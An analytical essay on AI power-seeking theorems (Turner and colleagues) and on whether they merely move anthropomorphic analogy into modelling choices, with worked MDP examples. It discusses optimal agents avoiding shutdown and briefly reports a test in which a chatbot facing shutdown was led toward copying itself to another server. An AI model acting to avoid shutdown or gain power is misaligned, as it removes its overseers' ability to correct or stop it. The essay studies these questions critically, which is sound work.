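# Do power-seeking theorems about AI remove the argument from analogy, or move it into modelling choices?

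## The dispute over human motives, and the model used to settle it

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about artificial agents whose goals are unknown. They show that in certain simplified environments, for most of the goals an agent could have, the best course is to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, and several colleagues developed the main ones from 2019 onwards. In AI safety, some researchers already expected very capable AI systems to acquire resources and control, possibly at people's expense, while others replied that this expectation projects human instincts onto machines. The theorems seem to meet that objection because their proofs don't assume any instincts, but someone has to choose a model before proving anything, and that choice may still depend on a comparison with humans.

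Careful versions of the expectation hold that machines would seek power as a means to other goals, not for its own sake. Steve Omohundro conjectured in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems would gain power in order to achieve their other goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because they have instrumental reasons to do so. Survival and resources are the usual examples. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagined an agent whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The agent turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment because it needs more computing power for the proof.

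### The charge of projection

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the sceptical case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argued that people conflate intelligence with a drive for dominance because the two went together in primate evolution. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and said it no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. AI systems, they added, did not go through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. To show that the link between intelligence and dominance is loose even among animals, they cited female Asian elephants, which live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and orangutans, which live largely alone.

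All this counts against a built-in will to dominate. It barely affects Bostrom's thesis, because the thesis does not depend on such a will and the article does not discuss instrumental goals.

In the online discussion that followed, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied with a toy model. A robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, even though the model includes no hatred or survival instinct. Zador objected that a robot that attacks people risks retaliation, while an all-powerful robot would have many other ways to protect its off switch. Russell answered that pressing the button is optimal in the model as he had defined it.

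Both sides had a point. A small model can show that a conclusion follows without assuming human motives, but it cannot show that the world is like the model. The later theorems have the same difficulty.

LeCun replied partly on engineering grounds, saying that designers would put safeguards into the objective and correct it when problems surfaced. He also held that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, and cited the orangutans again. This second point is also an argument from analogy, based on orangutans instead of humans.

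The psychologist Steven Pinker addressed the instrumental argument in a podcast debate with Russell, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He said that the fear of a will to power "confuses intelligence with dominance", and he called it a fallacy to infer that an intelligent system must protect its own existence because it cannot reach its goal otherwise. He gave the examples of his iPhone, which does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and a bee, which dies when it stings for the good of the colony.

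These examples refute the claim that every complex system works for its own survival, but Bostrom's claim is weaker. An iPhone does not choose among plans, and the bee's death happens to serve a goal, the survival of the colony. A believer in instrumental convergence can grant that such goals exist but say that they are rare. Showing that they are rare requires some way of counting goals, and in 2020 neither side in the debate offered one.

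Pinker also objected that only a foolish designer would give a powerful system a single goal, when even a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because any set of goals amounts to one ranking of possible futures, and designers will leave out things that people care about. Nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, he said, but many people would be upset if a machine changed it. He added that the problem he foresaw did not depend on a desire to dominate, and that he knew of no serious thinker in the field who believed it did.

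In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a different complaint, which is partly about wording and is harder to answer with a theorem. She revives Drew McDermott's 1976 warning against "wishful mnemonics". McDermott argued that a programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND has assumed what needed to be shown, and should instead name it G0034 and see whether anyone is still impressed. Mitchell finds the same habit in talk of what the Go-playing program AlphaGo "thought" and what its "goal" was.

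Mitchell also doubts that a system's capability is separate from its aims, a point on which LeCun, Zador and Pinker all agree with Bostrom. In her view, nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" separable from emotion, cultural bias and common sense, so a superintelligence that pursues paperclips to the end of the world may be incoherent. If she is right, the flaw lies in the picture of an agent as a fixed goal plus a perfect calculator, from which the theorems start. But her evidence comes from human minds, and concluding that a machine's abilities must depend on one another as ours do is again an argument from analogy.

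The dispute continues. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, then showed it an email announcing its shutdown and explaining how it might copy itself to another server. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." When the magazine's reporter asked whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, Hinton answered with the argument from subgoals. He therefore explained the same event both by comparing AI with people and by Bostrom's thesis. On the other side, an essay on the website Human Progress argues that instrumental convergence itself "over-analogizes AI with biologically evolved organisms".

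### What the theorems were meant to settle

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues, first circulated in 2019 and addresses this dispute directly. The 2021 version contains the theorems in the form people now discuss. The introduction cites LeCun and Zador, Pinker and Mitchell for the possibility that worries about power-seeking simply come from anthropomorphism. The paper then aims to show that power-seeking tendencies "arise not from anthropomorphism, but from certain graphical symmetries" in the environment. A symmetry here is, roughly, a way of matching everything the agent can reach through one action with part of what it can reach through another.

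The same paper notes that many real tasks hide part of the situation from the agent, and that the policies machines learn are rarely optimal. It states that its results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". Turner was blunter in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that the paper by itself should not much change anyone's estimate of the risk from real AI.

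So the claim about anthropomorphism can be true without establishing the claim about future machines. Turner and colleagues could be right that the tendency they describe does not depend on human psychology, even if only systems that no one will ever build would have it.

### Markov decision processes

The theorems are about Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model an environment that changes in steps. At each step, the environment is in one **state**, which includes everything the model represents, and the agent takes an **action**. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the environment got there. Turner uses Pac-Man as an example in a 2019 post on his website, TurnTrout. The state is the game screen, and an action is a move the player can make from there.

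A **policy** is a rule, set in advance, that assigns an action to every state of the game, including screens the player may never see.

A **reward function** assigns a number to each state, and in the theorems it stands for the agent's goal. Pac-Man's usual scoring gives one reward function, but the same maze and the same ghosts are compatible with endless others, including one that gives the highest number to being eaten. Turner and colleagues therefore start from an MDP with the reward function taken out. They hold the rules of the environment fixed, let the goal vary, and ask what the best policies for all these goals have in common. (Turner later put a warning at the top of his post. To treat reward functions as specifying goals, he now thinks, is a misconception about trained systems, where reward works more like a setting that controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the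 system. The mathematics stands either way, but the warning matters for what it can describe.)

The **discount rate**, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later rewards count. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its total is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ at one half, a reward one step away counts half as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. An agent with γ near 0 goes for the best next state, while for an agent with γ near 1, where it ends up matters far more than what it passes on the way. At γ = 1 the sum of rewards can grow without limit, so the theorems for that case use the average reward per step.

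An **optimal policy** is one that earns the highest possible total or average reward for a given reward function and discount rate. Every finite MDP has at least one. The reward function need not represent a sensible goal. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as their formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

In a **terminal state**, every action leads back to the same state. Modellers often use one to represent shutdown or death, such as Pac-Man's "game over" screen. The agent collects the terminal state's reward again at every later step. The definition of an MDP doesn't require this reward to be low, so a reward function that gives shutdown the highest reward can make it the best state to aim for.

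An MDP also has no part that corresponds to fear or ambition. It would even pass McDermott's test, because every theorem stays true if we rename the reward function "list of numbers" and the optimal policy "rule with the largest weighted sum". People bring back the familiar words when they apply the result to a machine.

### Candy now, or wait

The post on TurnTrout uses a small environment of five circles joined by arrows. Two arrows leave the starting circle, one to candy and the other to a circle marked "wait". From "wait", two more arrows lead to chocolate and to a hug with a friend. Candy, chocolate and the hug are terminal states, meaning that each has a single outgoing arrow, which loops back to itself. No arrow leads back to an earlier circle.

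So an agent at the start has three possible futures. It can take the candy and have candy for ever, or wait one step and then settle permanently on either the chocolate or the hug. An agent that waits can no longer get the candy, but it can still choose between the other two.

A reward function for this environment is a list of five numbers, one for each circle, including "wait". Whether an optimal policy takes the candy or waits depends on those numbers and on γ. The environment contains no resources and no other people, so nobody can lose anything to the agent. It relates to power-seeking only if someone interprets the candy as shutdown, or as any other event that ends the agent's choices, and waiting as remaining able to choose.

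### Two answers

On one view, the theorems replace the analogy. The argument now starts from the structure of an environment and derives the behaviour that is best in it, rather than inferring that intelligent machines will seek power because intelligent animals like us do. Anyone who accepts the definitions has to accept the result. Turner takes this view quite far in his 2019 post. He concedes that no one can write down the true MDP for a real-world task, but he thinks the better argument is that "no reasonable model could fail to exhibit" the tendency to seek power.

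The other view focuses on the word "reasonable". Whoever drew the five circles chose to count chocolate and the hug as two outcomes, where another modeller might have drawn a single circle for "something other than candy". Someone also has to decide how to count reward functions before a claim about most of them means anything. On this view, a proof validly derives the behaviour from such choices, but if the only reason for a choice is that the machine seems like some agent we already know, the argument still depends on the analogy, which has moved into the model.

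Recent philosophical work has mostly questioned how strong the conclusion is. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the fear of catastrophe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, builds a formal framework and finds "at least an element of truth" in the thesis, though perhaps little predictive value. But a conclusion can be weak without resting on analogy. The five-circle model involves several separate choices, and a person could justify one with a proof, another with a measurement, and a third only with the feeling that agents are like this.

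## What the 2021 theorems prove

Each theorem compares what an agent can reach by one route with what it can reach by another. If the options on the first route match some of the options on the second, the second route is at least as good for most goals. "Options", "match" and "most" have exact mathematical definitions, and the candy environment is small enough for a reader to check them by hand.

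### Visit distributions

A starting state and a policy determine where the agent goes, apart from chance. Turner and colleagues represent the result as a **visit distribution**, which lists the expected number of visits to each state, with γ discounting later visits just as it discounts later rewards.

In the candy environment, an agent that waits and then settles on chocolate is at the start now, at "wait" one step later, and at chocolate at every step after that. Its visit distribution is

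start 1, wait γ, chocolate γ²/(1 − γ), candy 0, hug 0

because γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … adds up to γ²/(1 − γ). An agent that takes the candy has 1 for the start, γ/(1 − γ) for candy and 0 elsewhere. The hug gives a third list, and there are no others. The theorems treat this set of lists as the agent's options, and the notation for the set available from a state s is F(s).

To get the total reward of a path, multiply each number in its list by the reward of that state and add up the results. The best an agent can do from s under a reward function R is the largest of these totals:

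V*_R(s, γ) = the maximum of f · R over all f in F(s)

The environment alone determines F(s), and the goal enters only through R.

Some lists are never the single best choice. For example, an agent that alternates forever between chocolate and a banana earns a mixture of the two rewards, which never exceeds the larger one. Turner and colleagues call a list non-dominated if it is strictly best for at least one reward function, and they write F_nd(s) for the non-dominated lists. Several of the theorems need a match only for these lists.

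### POWER and optimality probability

POWER measures how well an agent can do from a state, on average over many goals. Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions. Then

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_D[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E_D is the average over reward functions R that come from D. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent already occupies, because nothing the agent does can change it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a total into a reward per step. An agent that earns 1 at every step from the next one onwards collects γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), and the factor turns that back into 1. Without it, the average would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

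Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The largest of n such numbers is n/(n + 1) on average. An agent on the candy has one possible future, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent at "wait" can pick the better of two final states, so its POWER is 2/3. At the start, a far-sighted agent can pick the best of three, so its POWER is 3/4. A very short-sighted agent at the start cares only about the next state, either candy or "wait", so its POWER is 2/3.

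POWER therefore depends on how patient the agent is. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner 2019), the first version of the paper, compares a state with two final options one step away and a state with three final options two steps away. With uniform rewards, the first state's POWER is 2/3 and the second's is 1/2 + γ/4, so the second state has more POWER only when γ is above 2/3.

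Empowerment, an older measure from information theory, equals the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach in n steps in simple deterministic environments. The modeller has to choose n, and Turner and colleagues give a small environment where the result keeps changing as n alternates between even and odd. POWER doesn't require choosing n, because the discount rate γ already weighs near and distant options, but it does require a distribution D over reward functions.

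The second quantity is **optimality probability**, written P_D(s, a, γ). It is the probability that a reward function drawn from D has an optimal policy that takes action a in state s.

For the candy environment it takes only a few lines to work out. Leave out the reward at the start, which every path earns, and convert the rest to a reward per step. Taking the candy is then worth R(candy), and waiting is worth

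(1 − γ) R(wait) + γ × the larger of R(chocolate) and R(hug)

With uniform rewards, the chance that R(candy) falls below a given number x between 0 and 1 is x. So the chance that waiting is optimal equals the average value of waiting, which is (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3, or 1/2 + γ/6. Waiting is therefore optimal for about half of reward functions when γ is near 0, and for two thirds when γ = 1.

### From random rewards to orbits

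These calculations assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, as did the theorems up to the sixth version of the paper. Turner noted in 2019 that the outcome could depend on the distribution. In one of his examples, two routes are equally likely to be optimal under uniform rewards, but one is more likely to be optimal under a skewed distribution.

From the seventh version on, the theorems no longer need the assumption. They concern what happens when the values of any given reward function are rearranged among the states. Each rearrangement is a **permutation**, which leaves the values unchanged, and the **orbit** of a reward function is the set of all variants that permutations produce.

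Take the values 10, 5 and 0, spread over the three final states, and a far-sighted agent. There are six ways to assign them.

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | candy |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | candy |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | wait |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | wait |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | wait |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | wait |

Four of the six assignments favour waiting. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the same numbers for a version of Pac-Man in which the three outcomes are immediate death, a cherry and an apple. Four of the six assignments also favour staying alive in that game.

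The full orbit is larger, because the permutations also move the values of the start and "wait". Five different values give 120 variants. A far-sighted agent disregards the two states it only passes through, and each of the three final states has the highest value of the three in 40 variants. Waiting is therefore optimal in 80 of the 120, again two thirds.

"Most" has a technical meaning here. Action a is at least as good as action a′ for most reward functions, written with the sign ≥most, if in every orbit at least as many variants strictly favour a as strictly favour a′. Ties are not counted. For example, a reward function that gives every state the same value is the only member of its orbit and favours neither action, so the orbit meets the condition with zero variants on each side. Each variant counts once, although Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that people may be more likely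 to specify some variants than others.

An even split also satisfies this definition, so the definition is weaker than the everyday word. Each theorem has a second clause to show that the tendency is real. If the richer side also offers some non-dominated option beyond the matching ones, the reverse statement is false, so in at least one orbit the richer side wins more often than it loses.

The theorems also make their comparisons in pairs. State A can have less POWER than B under most variants, and B less than C under most variants, without most variants ranking all three in that order, because the two majorities may contain different variants.

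The definition also applies to distributions over reward functions. A distribution's orbit contains the distributions that result from the same permutations. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, a permutation changes nothing, so the orbit contains only the original distribution over reward functions. A result that holds for at least half of the orbit must then hold for that original distribution, so the new theorems still cover the case the older versions dealt with.

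### The swap argument

All the proofs use the same idea. In the candy environment, some reward functions make candy strictly best for a far-sighted agent. Exchanging the values of candy and chocolate in any of these functions gives chocolate the highest value of the three, so waiting becomes strictly best. The exchange therefore turns a reward function that favours the smaller side into one that favours the larger side.

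Exchanging the values of candy and chocolate never turns two different reward functions into the same one, because repeating the exchange recovers the original. So at least as many variants favour waiting as favour candy. More favour waiting overall, because when the hug has the highest value, waiting is best both before and after the exchange, and those variants have no counterpart that favours candy.

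For the general case, write small(R) for the best total on the side with fewer options and large(R) for the best total on the side with more. Let φ be a swap of states that turns every option on the smaller side into an option on the larger side, and let φR be the reward function after the same swap. If R favours the smaller side, so that small(R) > large(R), then

large(φR) ≥ small(R) > large(R) ≥ small(φR)

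The first step holds because each option on the smaller side has a counterpart on the larger side that earns the same under φR as the original does under R. The last step uses the same fact with R and φR exchanged. So φR favours the larger side. Replacing the totals with averages over a distribution gives the corresponding argument for POWER.

Any comparison with familiar agents must therefore enter before the proof, through the choice of options, the claim that those options match, or the decision to count every variant once.

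### Results that hold for every discount rate

Proposition 6.6 is about states. Suppose that F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), meaning that some swap of states turns every list in F_nd(s′) into a list in F(s). The swap may exchange several pairs of states at once. Then for every γ from 0 to 1 and every bounded distribution of rewards,

POWER_D(s, γ) ≥most POWER_D(s′, γ)

In plain words, a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most distributions.

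The candy environment doesn't meet this condition. An agent on the candy spends every step in the same state, while an agent at "wait" spends one step there and the rest somewhere else. No relabelling of states turns the candy's list of visited states into any of the lists available from "wait". With uniform rewards, "wait" still has more POWER, as the calculation above showed, but Proposition 6.6 can't be used to prove this.

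Adding a state called "unwrap" between the start and the candy repairs the match, because both routes then take two steps. Exchanging "unwrap" with "wait" and candy with chocolate turns the single path through "unwrap" into the path through "wait" to chocolate, step for step. The hug remains as an extra option. The condition therefore holds, and the result follows for both patient and impatient agents.

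Proposition 6.9 concerns actions rather than states. Let F_a be the lists available from s if the agent takes action a there, and F_a′ the lists available if it takes a′. The proposition assumes that F_a contains a copy of F_a′, and it has two parts, both of which hold for every γ from 0 to 1.

- If the agent cannot come back to s after taking a′, then the expected POWER after a is ≥most the expected POWER after a′.
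- If the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of those two actions at s (or an action with the same effects), then P_D(s, a, γ) ≥most P_D(s, a′, γ).

Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads to greater expected POWER. So the first part of the proposition means that keeping options open tends to seek POWER, and the second part means that it tends to be optimal. In the environment with "unwrap", waiting satisfies both. Their informal example is a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce the robot's options, so the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to do so.

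The paper calls the symmetries behind these two results "hard-to-satisfy". The paths must correspond one to one, including the time the agent spends in each state, so a single extra step on one side can break the correspondence.

### Results for far-sighted agents

The remaining results concern an agent with γ = 1, which maximises its average reward per step. This average depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, so states it only passes through don't matter. Turner and colleagues call these long-run shares a recurrent state distribution, and RSD(s) is the set of these distributions that an agent can bring about from s. From the start of the candy environment there are three: all the time on candy, all on chocolate, or all on the hug. None of them includes the step through "wait", which spoiled the match before.

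Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run outcomes, D_large and D_small, both inside RSD(s). It requires that D_large contain a copy of D_small, and that no other non-dominated outcome share a state with either set. Under those conditions,

P(D_large, average) ≥most P(D_small, average)

where P(D_large, average) is the probability that an average-optimal policy ends up in D_large. The requirement about shared states keeps the swap from changing the value of some third outcome that might be better than both. In the candy environment D_small contains the candy outcome and D_large the other two. There is no third group, so the theorem applies directly. A companion result, Proposition 6.12, uses a similar match of long-run outcomes to compare the POWER of two states at γ = 1.

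Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state x in which the agent can stay for ever. If there is at least one other such state, then

P(all of RSD(s) except staying in x, average) ≥most P(staying in x, average)

With two or more others, the reverse statement fails.

The strict results about POWER extend to discount rates (γ) just below 1, because POWER changes continuously there. How close to 1 the rate must be depends on the distribution. For optimality probability, Turner and colleagues leave the connection between γ = 1 and γ near 1 to future work.

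In one example, candy has reward 0.995, chocolate has reward 1, and everything else has reward 0. At γ = 0.99, waiting for the chocolate is worth 0.99 per step and taking the candy is worth 0.995, so the agent takes the candy even though chocolate has the highest reward. Turner used a similar construction in 2019 to show that, however close γ is to 1, the optimal choice under some reward functions is not yet the long-run one. Such cases make little difference when rewards are drawn uniformly. Waiting is then optimal with probability 0.665 at γ = 0.99, compared with two thirds at γ = 1.

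### Shutdown and Pac-Man

Corollary 6.14 covers where an agent stays, but not which states it passes through. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can stand still in the centre of a room. For most reward functions, the robot won't stay there forever, but it may well pass through.

Shutdown differs from the centre of the room because an agent cannot leave a terminal state, so an agent whose best long-run outcome lies elsewhere has to avoid shutdown altogether. If the model represents shutdown as one terminal state and the agent can reach at least two other states where it can stay indefinitely, average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

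But the corollary applies to chocolate as much as to shutdown. In the candy environment, a far-sighted agent goes somewhere other than the chocolate under two thirds of the variants. Any one resting place is the agent's choice under fewer variants than all the others combined. The agent tends to avoid shutdown because the model counts shutdown as one outcome and counts the alternatives separately.

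In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, a ghost is nearby on the left. Going left leads to a "game over" state that shows the final screen, while going in other directions keeps thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. By Corollary 6.14, most reward functions make it average-optimal not to go left, including many that have nothing to do with eating pellets. Some of the remaining outcomes are also "game over" states, with different final screens, so an agent that avoids this ghost may be heading for a later death that earns it more reward.

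Turner (2022) reprints these theorems in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that he proves "reasonably broad conditions" under which instrumental convergence holds, but he only predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. That prediction needs further premises, because neither Corollary 6.14 nor the Pac-Man example includes other people.

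### From one half to three quarters

The 2021 theorems guarantee only that the larger side wins in at least half of the untied variants, no matter how much larger it is. Turner and colleagues asked whether more symmetries would strengthen the tendency. Turner and Tadepalli prove that they do in an appendix to their 2022 paper.

Turner and Tadepalli's test case is a small environment from the 2021 paper. It has four states in which the agent can stay for ever, one of which is terminal. The 2021 result guaranteed that avoiding the terminal state is average-optimal for at least half of every orbit. Turner and Tadepalli raise this bound to three quarters.

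The proof applies the swap argument three times to each variant that makes the terminal state strictly best, exchanging that state's value with the value of each of the other three states in turn. Each swap gives a variant that favours avoiding the terminal state, and these variants are all distinct, even when they come from different starting variants. So at least three variants favour avoidance for every one that makes the terminal state strictly best.

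More generally, if the larger set contains n separate copies of the smaller one, and the third outcomes meet the same condition as in Theorem 6.13, the ratio is at least n to 1. The larger side then wins at least n/(n + 1) of the untied variants. In the candy environment, n is 2, so the bound is two thirds, which matches the table. Because the bound counts only whole copies, it guarantees only one half when there are two death states and three others. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the ratio of three to two also holds in such cases, but they don't prove the general statement.

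"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. The theorem would give this figure if the model had about a million other long-run outcomes for every one that immediate death allows, but the paper does not count them. The strength of the result therefore depends directly on how finely the modeller divides up the outcomes.

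### More POWER, but optimal less often

An action that leads to a state with more POWER can be less likely to be optimal, so the link between POWER and what optimal policies tend to do is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues give an example in Appendix B, where an agent can go north or north-east. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east to a state with POWER 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with probability 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3.

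These numbers come from the layout of the states. At the northern state, the agent can stay forever or move to the north-eastern state, from which it must continue to one of two final states. It therefore has three long-run options from the northern state and two from the north-eastern state, which gives 3/4 and 2/3 respectively.

At the start, the agent should go north and stay there if the northern state has the highest reward of the three resting places, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise one of the two final states is best, and the agent should go there directly through the north-east, because going north first would delay its arrival by a step. So for two thirds of reward functions, the agent should not go north, even though it would have more POWER there.

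The two measures differ because POWER averages how well an agent can do, while optimality probability counts how often an action comes out best. They are sure to agree only under further conditions on the environment. Turner and colleagues describe one such case, in which two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. There, the action with more outcomes tends both to seek POWER and to be average-optimal. The counterexample doesn't fit this case because both actions give access to the same two final states.

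Turner and colleagues prove what follows at a fork of this kind. They also write that such forks "seem reasonably common" in environments where some actions are irreversible, but this is their impression of the environments people build and study, and they report no count.

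## When a modelling assumption rests on analogy

Every model simplifies, and most rely partly on a comparison. Identifying an analogy in a model therefore requires a definition of analogy that excludes ordinary simplification.

### What an argument by analogy is

An **argument by analogy** starts from known similarities between two things and infers a further similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls the better-known thing the source and the other the target. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine, hoping to find a treatment for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann inferred that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then on people showed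 it was an effective painkiller.

The argument from human motives has the same form. Humans are intelligent and seek power, and a future machine will be intelligent, so it will probably seek power.

The meperidine case also shows that an analogy can serve merely as inspiration. Schaumann got the idea from the mouse tails, but after the trials nobody needed the tails as evidence for it. So it is no objection to the power-seeking theorems if someone first thought of them while watching people.

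An **idealisation** is a deliberately false assumption about the system being modelled. A physicist who treats a slope as frictionless assumes that friction makes too little difference to matter, and she can check this by measuring the friction. She doesn't rely on a comparison with some familiar frictionless slope. The finite list of states in the theorems is an idealisation of this kind.

A **stipulation** fixes the meaning of a word, so it cannot be false. Turner and colleagues may define POWER as they like, but anyone who then says that POWER is what people fear in a powerful machine is making a claim that needs a reason.

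### The removal argument

Turner and colleagues' denial of anthropomorphism rests on reasoning with four steps, the removal argument:

1. The proofs use only formal premises, about states, actions, rewards and swaps of states.
2. None of these premises mentions human beings or other animals.
3. A conclusion that follows from premises of this kind owes nothing to facts about humans.
4. So the conclusion that most reward functions favour keeping options open owes nothing to facts about humans.

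This claim is right about the theorems. Anyone can check the swap argument without a view on human nature, and it would still be valid if no human had ever wanted power.

Each theorem is a conditional. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, and certain further conditions hold, then the action with more options tends to be optimal. To conclude anything about a real machine, we also have to assume that the machine and its surroundings satisfy the "if" part, at least approximately. We then have to connect the machine's behaviour with an optimal policy, and its goal with the count of reward functions. The proof can't establish these assumptions, because they are claims about the world. Thorstad, building on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, holds that the case for harmful power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about the agents.

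The second step also achieves less than it seems to. A premise that doesn't refer to humans may still be supported only by a likeness to humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from nineteenth-century physics. Each chemical element gives off light at particular frequencies, which appear as lines in its spectrum. Some physicists thought of atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched the lines for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator. The equations for oscillators were correct and don't refer to tuning forks, but quantum theory later showed that atomic spectra have an entirely different explanation. The analogy with sound lay in the decision to apply those equations to atoms, so checking the equations could not have exposed the mistake.

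### A test for relocated analogies

An assumption is a **relocated analogy** if changing it would change the conclusion and the only reason for making it is that the modelled system resembles a familiar one. For power-seeking, the familiar systems are people, animals and other agents we already know.

A modeller can support an assumption in three ways other than analogy. They can derive it from something already established, measure the systems in question, or show that the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same under every reasonable alternative to the assumption. If the conclusion is robust, it doesn't matter why the modeller chose the assumption.

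An assumption that matters but has no support, not even a resemblance, is a guess. An analogy that has been moved into a modelling assumption may well be true, as Schaumann's guess about painkilling was. The test shows only what kind of support an assumption has.

### The test applied to used cars

George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market is a good neutral case because economists agree that it is important and its assumptions are plainly unrealistic. Sugden (2000) examines it closely in *Credible Worlds*. In the model, owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. A car's quality is defined as its monetary value to its owner, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Quality is spread evenly from zero to some maximum.

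At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell, so the average car on sale is worth p/2 to its owner. To a buyer it is worth

3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4

which is less than the price. So nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If neither side knows the quality of individual cars, trade takes place as usual.

Akerlof assumes that traders are indifferent to risk. But buyers who dislike risk would pay even less than 3p/4 for a car of unknown quality, so the market would still collapse and the assumption passes.

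The assumption that buyers value cars half as much again as their owners do matters more. If a car is worth k times as much to a buyer as to its owner, the average car on sale is worth kp/2 to the buyer. If k is at least 2, that is at least the price, so every car can find a buyer. The collapse also depends on the worst cars being worthless. If the worst car is instead worth $1,000 to its owner, and buyers still value cars half as much again, then at a price of $3,000 the average car on sale is worth $2,000 to its owner and $3,000 to a buyer, so trade is possible. Cars worth more than $3,000 to their owners still stay off the market. Bad cars then drive out good ones without destroying the market, which is closer to what Akerlof set out to explain, since people do buy used cars. Defending either assumption would require measuring how people value cars.

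The assumption that sellers know more than buyers matters most, because trade returns without it. Sugden points out that Akerlof offered no evidence that owners of nearly new cars know much more about them than buyers do. Many readers will grant this from experience, and an economist could check it by having mechanics inspect the cars. Akerlof then extended the idea to other markets and called the insurance market "strictly analogous" to cars. If the only reason to think that customers know more than insurers about their own risks is that insurance looks like the car market, the analogy has moved into the assumption. The assumption would rest on measurement instead if someone compared what customers knew with the claims they later made.

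The same assumption can rest on analogy in one application and not in another. Anyone can check whether a power-seeking theorem applies to Pac-Man by reading the rules of the game, but the only reason to apply it to a future machine may be that the machine seems similar.

### Formal and material likeness

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse worked out what makes a scientific analogy acceptable, in an account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She called two systems formally analogous if the same formal theory describes both. Wires and pipes are formally analogous because the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow times a constant. A material analogy consists of similarities that people can observe before they have any theory, such as the similarity between an echo and a reflection.

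Hesse thought that in a good argument by analogy, the source and target have some material likeness, the known features are causally linked to the inferred one in the source, and the target isn't known to lack anything essential to that link. If LeCun and Zador are right about natural selection, the analogy from primates to machines fails the last requirement, because machines lack an essential cause of dominance in primates.

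The theorems provide a different link, which is that keeping options open serves most goals whatever the agent's history, so the absence of natural selection no longer matters. If humans and machines both satisfied a theorem's conditions, they would be formally analogous in Hesse's sense, and the result about machines would follow directly from the theorem, without reference to humans. But engineers know that wires and pipes obey the same equation because they have measured both, whereas somebody still has to show that a machine satisfies the theorem's conditions.

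The encyclopedia rejects Hesse's demand for material likeness as too strict, because mathematicians and physicists have made important inferences from formal analogies alone. On this view, defenders of the theorems don't need machines to look or act like people, but they still need evidence that the formal description fits the machines.

### Models as cases and as credible worlds

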